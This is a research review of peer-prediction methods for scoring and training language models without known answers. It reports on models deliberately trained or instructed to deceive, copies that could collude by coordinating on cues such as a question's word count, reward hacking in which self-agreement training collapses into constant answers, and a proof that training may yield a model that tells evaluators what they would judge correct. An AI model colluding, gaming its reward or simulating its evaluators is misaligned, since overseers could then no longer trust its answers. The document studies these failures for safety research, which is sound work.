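### Training a deceptive model to be accurate again

The training experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues first made it less truthful by training it on 50,000 false answers written by a model. They then tried to restore its truthfulness without using any correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including maths, science, law and general knowledge. They rewrote multiple-choice questions to require written answers, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Several participants answered each question, and the expert, SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters, supplied the probabilities for the peer scores. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained the damaged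 model on 120,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

The original model was right 50.8% of the time. The table shows its accuracy after different amounts of deceptive training and after further training on peer scores.

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy after deceptive training | After 1,600 steps on peer scores | After 6,400 steps | Share of the loss recovered |
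|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.8% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 43.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 41.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

This recovered about half of the drop, though Qiu and colleagues describe it as most. Most of the improvement came in the first 1,600 steps, and accuracy then levelled off below where it started.

For comparison, they also built training pairs from an LLM judge's ratings. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert did better than both a judge of the same size and Mistral-7B, a judge with about 50 times as many parameters. Their chart doesn't label the judges' accuracies, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The result is still striking because a model as small as SmolLM-135M can't answer most of these questions itself.

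Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method withstands optimisation pressure, meaning that a model trained on the score doesn't learn to exploit its errors. This experiment is a weak test of that because the organiser scored a fixed set of answers before training began, so the model couldn't try new answers and learn which ones fooled the expert. Training on peer scores also had little effect on a model that hadn't been made deceptive, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can make an ordinary model more accurate.

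### Small experts and larger deceivers

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether peer scores can detect deception. In each test, all participants were copies of one model, either Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma2-27B. The researchers instructed some copies to answer informatively and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. The experts and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers measured how well a statistical model could identify the honest participants from the scores.

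LLM judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, which would happen if they preferred the convincing falsehoods. Peer scores still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and generally became more reliable as the gap grew. Only one pairing tested had a ratio above 100, Gemma2-27B with the 135-million-parameter expert, at 200. Peer scores also became more reliable with more participants, and combining several experts usually worked better than using the best one alone.

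Surprisingly, a weaker expert does better. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who hears from an informant and then has to predict what a defendant will say. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant makes little difference. A less capable juror has to rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm, which widens the gap between the two informants' scores.

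This explanation fits the deception tests but not all of the paper's other results. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores predicted whether an answer was correct. The participants were four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlations.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
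| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because each answer can only be right or wrong. The best peer prediction expert was the third smallest, not the smallest. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. If a capable juror simply needed the informant less, the correlation should have shrunk towards zero, not become negative.

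One possible reason for the reversal is that pointwise mutual information rewards surprising agreement. Suppose a capable expert gives the right answer a 90% probability, which rises to 97% after it sees that the source gave that answer. If the target also gives the right answer, the source scores ln(0.97/0.90) ≈ 0.07. If the source and target instead make the same mistake, and seeing the source's answer raises the expert's probability for that mistake from 2% to 20%, the source scores ln(0.20/0.02) ≈ 2.3. A weak expert is less prone to undervalue the right answer because it gives that answer a lower probability to begin with.

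The theory doesn't predict that weak experts will do better either. Under the guarantee that Lu and colleagues proved for reviews, a participant's possible gain from lying grows with the language model's prediction error, and a weaker model should make larger errors. The advantage of small experts is therefore an experimental finding that might not hold for other models or tasks. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and choosing the best. That is sensible, but the organiser still needs some verified answers and must hope that the same expert works on questions nobody can check.

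Qiu and colleagues tested whether the deception results arose simply because honest answers resemble each other and the expert scores the most common kind of answer highest. They used equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, drawn from three model families, and found similar trends. But the mix of participants can matter. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, deceptive answers scored higher once at least half of the participants were deceptive.

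The peer scores also tracked accuracy much better in some subjects than others. When Qiu and colleagues averaged each model's scores and accuracy within each domain, the correlation between the two was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. They suggest this is because models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. The scores worked best in subjects where answers are often easiest to check by other means.

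In most of these tests, the deceptive models were following instructions to lie. Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned to mislead people as a side effect of training on human feedback, and again found that weaker experts did better. None of the deceptive models was optimizing its peer score, so the tests don't show how well the method would work against one that was. The models are also all old and far less capable than the best models of late 2026. The largest, Llama-3.1-405B from 2024, was used only to test whether larger models score higher (they did).

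The method needs more resources than an LLM judge but far fewer than human evaluation. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on all 37,000 questions with a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, while an LLM judge takes 10 to 30 hours to evaluate one such model.

### Peer Elicitation Games

Qiu and colleagues have models score each other's answers through an expert. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, instead have several models judge another model's answers, and use peer prediction to encourage the judges to report honestly. They wanted to improve on the consensus game, an earlier method in which one model writes answers, another checks them, and both are rewarded when they agree. This is output agreement, so the checker may gain by approving a false answer.

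A Peer Elicitation Game has one generator and at least two discriminators, which are built on different language models. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator receives a batch of at least four questions. For each one, it also receives an instruction to write either a correct answer or an incorrect one.
2. Each discriminator labels every answer as correct or incorrect.
3. The organiser pays each discriminator by the determinant mechanism, comparing its labels with those of each other discriminator and adding up the payments.
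4. The generator earns a reward for each answer that the majority labels as the instruction intended.
5. All the models adjust the probabilities of their responses towards those that earn more.

The last step adjusts the probabilities of the models' responses without changing the models' weights. The organiser multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with how much that response would increase the reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if a discriminator gives "correct" a 60% chance, and the exponent for "correct" is 0.5 higher than for "incorrect", the new chance of "correct" is 0.6 × e^0.5 / (0.6 × e^0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 71%.

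Kong's proof carries over, so it is a dominant strategy for each discriminator to report its own judgement. Chen and colleagues also prove that each model's average reward approaches that of the best fixed policy, and that the models' behaviour converges to a truthful equilibrium. The average payment is never negative, but a single payment can be, contrary to what they state. This noise matters less for models than for people, because the game updates each discriminator according to its expected payment instead of a single draw.

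"Truthful" here means that a discriminator reports what it believes, even if the belief is false. The reward gives it no reason to reconsider a false belief. Relabelling is still a risk, because if all the discriminators swapped "correct" and "incorrect", the majority vote would reward the generator for wrong answers. Chen and colleagues address this by assuming that the models' policies stay close to a reference policy, such as honest reporting. The game is therefore better suited to maintaining honesty in models that are already fairly honest than to correcting dishonest ones.

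They report that the game improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on several benchmarks, including ARC (school science questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat models with 65 billion. But the game also combines the opinions of several models by majority vote, which often improves accuracy by itself, so not all of the gain can be credited to the incentive to be honest.

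### Training models on a shared answer

A more recent method uses peer scores to decide how much each model should learn from its own answers. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models (Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) solve maths problems together. The models answer one after another in a random order, and each is given the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference because the model that produced it was given all the others.

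Each earlier answer gets a score r, the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the last answer. The model that wrote the answer also supplies these probabilities, so there is no separate expert. That model then trains on its own answer with the weight

1 / (1 + e^(r/3))

An answer that raises the log-probability of the reference by 6 gets a weight of 12%, and one that lowers it by 6 gets 88%. The last model trains on its own answer with full weight.

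After five rounds, the models' average accuracy had risen by 2.2 percentage points on a set of competition problems, 3.0 on simultaneous equations and 4.3 on multi-step arithmetic. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters showed similar gains. In a test with two LLaMA models, of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, both improved, so the gains didn't come only from a weaker model copying a stronger one.

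It isn't obvious why this works. Feng and colleagues say that models whose answers disagree with the reference should change more. But the published formula trains each model to repeat its own answer, and does so most strongly when that answer predicts the reference badly. Peer prediction does the opposite, rewarding answers that predict well. Only the last model trains directly on the reference. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training and training on majority votes don't explain the gains, which suggests that the interaction between models helps.

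The models also trained on the questions later used to test them, though without seeing the correct answers. Feng and colleagues found that models trained on 500 solved problems from another collection improved less, but this comparison favours the new method because only its models had practised on the test questions. Feng and colleagues list tests on new questions as future work.

A single model can also supply all the labels. Anthropic describes a 2025 method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The model is then trained on those labels. The method relies on agreement among one model's own judgements instead of agreement between peers.

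## Whether the guarantees carry over to AI models (2025–2026)

Methods that score models against one another treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. The theory behind them assumes that participants' errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed, and it mostly covers cases where only one participant changes strategy. Language models often violate both conditions. Training, unlike payment, also has to shape what a model will do later, when nobody is scoring its answers.

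### Models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

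More recent models show it too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which response was better in each of 400 pairs with known answers. They converted the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
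|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the reference answers may explain part of this, because each one would count against all the accurate judges at once. Reversing up to 10% of the answers at random barely changed the correlation among open-weight models, but such mistakes could matter more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

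Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both say 60% on a question will have the same error.

### What shared mistakes do to the scores

Suppose several language models review solutions to maths problems, and 60% of the solutions are correct. A shared misconception makes them all misjudge the same fifth of the correct solutions and the same fifth of the incorrect ones, but they judge the rest correctly. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in two real models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. They were both wrong on about 22% of one leaderboard's questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those, although they have no publicly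 known connection.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, the reviewers always match on a shared solution and match 51% of the time on unrelated ones, so each earns 0.49. If they made the same number of errors, but independently, each would earn 0.17. A newcomer that is always right would match the others on 80% of shared solutions and earn 0.29.

The surrogate method has the same problem. Because the reviewers always agree, it estimates both error rates as zero, when both are actually 20%. The table gives average scores when the peers all have the misconception and everyone reports with full confidence.

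| | Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment | Surrogate Brier score, estimated error rates | Surrogate Brier score, real error rates | Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the misconception | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Model that is always right | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even with the real error rates, the correction doesn't score the accurate model higher, because it assumes that the reference's errors are unrelated to those of the model being scored, and here they are identical.

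One possible remedy is to condition on the shared information, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues do to catch workers who copy from an AI. The organiser could group the solutions by the verdict of another model with the same misconception, then compare solutions only within a group. The reviewers with the misconception would earn nothing, because within a group they always give the same answer. A single accurate model would also earn nothing, since its peers' answers never vary. But two accurate models scored against each other would earn 0.31. Conditioning therefore removes the reward for the shared mistake, but it rewards a model for correcting the mistake only if a peer corrects it too. Zhang, Pang and colleagues didn't test the method on groups of models.

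Using a wider range of models is another remedy, with mixed results so far. In the table from Hossain and colleagues, adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, but the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was still more accurate. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group was the most accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of small models on rough numerical estimates. None of 4,928 mixed teams did significantly better than the best single-model team. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

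Choosing models from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead measured how much two models' writing has in common by testing how well a compression program can shorten their answers together, after allowing for how often each character occurs. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the least similar pairs had 48% less excess agreement on wrong answers than the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers didn't predict this excess agreement. The study didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more accurate.

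A few verified answers can expose errors that judges share, but don't make those errors easy to correct. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted labels to choose among four ways of combining judges' votes. The average gain was 0.12 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues recommend using verified answers to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it grades.

### When every copy changes at once

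An equilibrium guarantees only that no participant can gain by deviating alone. Copies of one model share the same weights, so a training step changes them all at once, and the guarantee doesn't rule out gains from such a joint change. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

Qiu and colleagues did test four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, instructing one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher once two of the four copies were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also calculated how a participant's score would change if it switched to deception while everyone else's answers stayed the same. On the whole, its score would fall, however many of the others were deceptive.

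That calculation again applies to a participant who deviates alone. In the other comparisons, several participants were instructed to deceive, but each could invent a different falsehood. Copies of a model that had learned to coordinate would be harder to detect.

The copies could coordinate without communicating because they all see the same question. For example, each copy could answer yes if the question has an even number of words and no otherwise. If half the questions have an even number of words, the copies would earn 0.5 under correlated agreement, as did the diners who rated restaurants by their tablecloths. Wording the question differently for each copy would remove this cue, but the copies could still use cues that rewording doesn't change, such as the topic.

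### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some training methods reward agreement among answers from a single model. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested a simple version on maths problems:

1. The model answers each question 32 times.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each response earns 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
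4. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model repeats the process on new questions.

This is essentially output agreement with copies of one model as the players. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) compared repeated judgements by the same model and found that their errors were almost perfectly correlated.

The method roughly doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the correct answers. With the third and hardest, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same moment, because the model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

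Shafayat and colleagues explain that a constant answer earns the highest possible reward. This is also true of output agreement, but there people have to coordinate on the answer. Here a single training process controls all the players. In principle, Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction would remove the reward for a constant answer, but it wouldn't prevent the trick of counting words.

The labels can also be wrong long before any collapse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish unlucky sampling from cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 60% of the time, the majority of 31 samples is right about 87% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong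 with those same probabilities. More samples make the label more consistent, but the organiser generally can't tell which case applies without outside information.

Training on these labels therefore mostly strengthens the answers the model already favors. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on a model's own outputs, including majority votes and the model's confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the collapse depended on how well the original model's confidence matched its accuracy, rather than on the details of the method.

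Several remedies have delayed or prevented the collapse in tests:

- **A few verified answers.** Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the hardest training set, about 170 questions, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop. This kept accuracy close to its peak.
- **Fixed labels.** They also took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training was more stable and performance was similar. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels.
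- **Easier questions.** Training on the easiest third of the questions allowed the model to keep improving for much longer. The organiser can pick these without correct answers, by choosing the questions on which the model agrees with itself most.
- **A second source of labels.** *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the labels from answers to a reworded question or from a separate reference model, which reduced collapse.

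Small datasets are also safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on 30 competition problems, it settled on an answer to each one and stopped changing. In experiments by He and colleagues, small datasets prevented collapse even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong.

These remedies make training more stable, but most don't provide independent evidence about which answers are right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. He et al. think external checks are more promising, especially for problems where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In their early tests of such checks, performance kept improving without collapsing.

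### Paying an agent and training one

Even a perfect reward might not produce an honest model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contrasts payment schemes with training. A payment scheme takes an agent's goals as given and makes honesty the agent's best choice in a particular situation. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works only if the auctioneer hands over the object. Someone who asks a trained model a question wants an honest answer without having to provide a reward. Training therefore has to give the model goals that lead it to answer honestly in new situations.

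Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most likely to be true. They prove that training can fail to produce an honest model under four conditions:

1. The model's reward depends on whether its answer matches an evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
3. The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training.
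4. Training might produce any model that earns the highest possible reward in the training situations.

Suppose people train a model to review maths solutions that are easy enough for them to check. The rules "say whether the solution is correct" and "say whether people would judge it correct" then produce the same answers and earn the same reward, so the training can't distinguish between them. The rules give different answers only when the model meets a wrong solution that would fool people. Friedl and colleagues call a model that follows the second rule an evaluation simulator.

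A second theorem covers an evaluator that makes mistakes in training. If the model can learn to predict those mistakes, then under some technical conditions every model that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. In the misconception example, a model that knew both the right answers and the misconception would earn 0.29 by being honest and 0.49 by repeating the mistake.

Friedl and colleagues mention the Bayesian truth serum as related work but don't analyse peer prediction. Defenders of peer prediction could point out that the first theorem applies equally to training on correct answers, so it gives no reason to prefer other kinds of feedback. The theorem also shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely this is. Real training may favour some models over others that earn the same reward, though not necessarily the honest ones.

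Defenders could also argue that peer prediction narrows the gap between training and use. It doesn't need known answers, so training can include hard questions that people can't check. An organiser can also keep using peer scores after training to choose among several models' answers. But any mistakes that peers share on hard questions then become part of the training, where the second theorem is a concern.

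Surrogate scoring rules partly address the second theorem, which assumes that the model earns its reward by matching the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator rejects 60% of correct solutions and accepts no incorrect ones. A model that is 90% sure a solution is correct expects the evaluator to accept it only 36% of the time, so if the model is rewarded for matching, it does better by saying "incorrect". With a surrogate score that uses the evaluator's error rates, the model does best by reporting 90%. As before, this fails if the model can predict the evaluator's errors from other features of the solution, or shares the misconception behind them.

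The training experiment by Qiu and colleagues doesn't resolve the disagreement. They trained and tested on separate halves of their questions, so the gains carried over to new questions. But both halves covered the same subjects and had answers that could be checked automatically, so the experiment didn't test whether a model stays honest on questions nobody can check.
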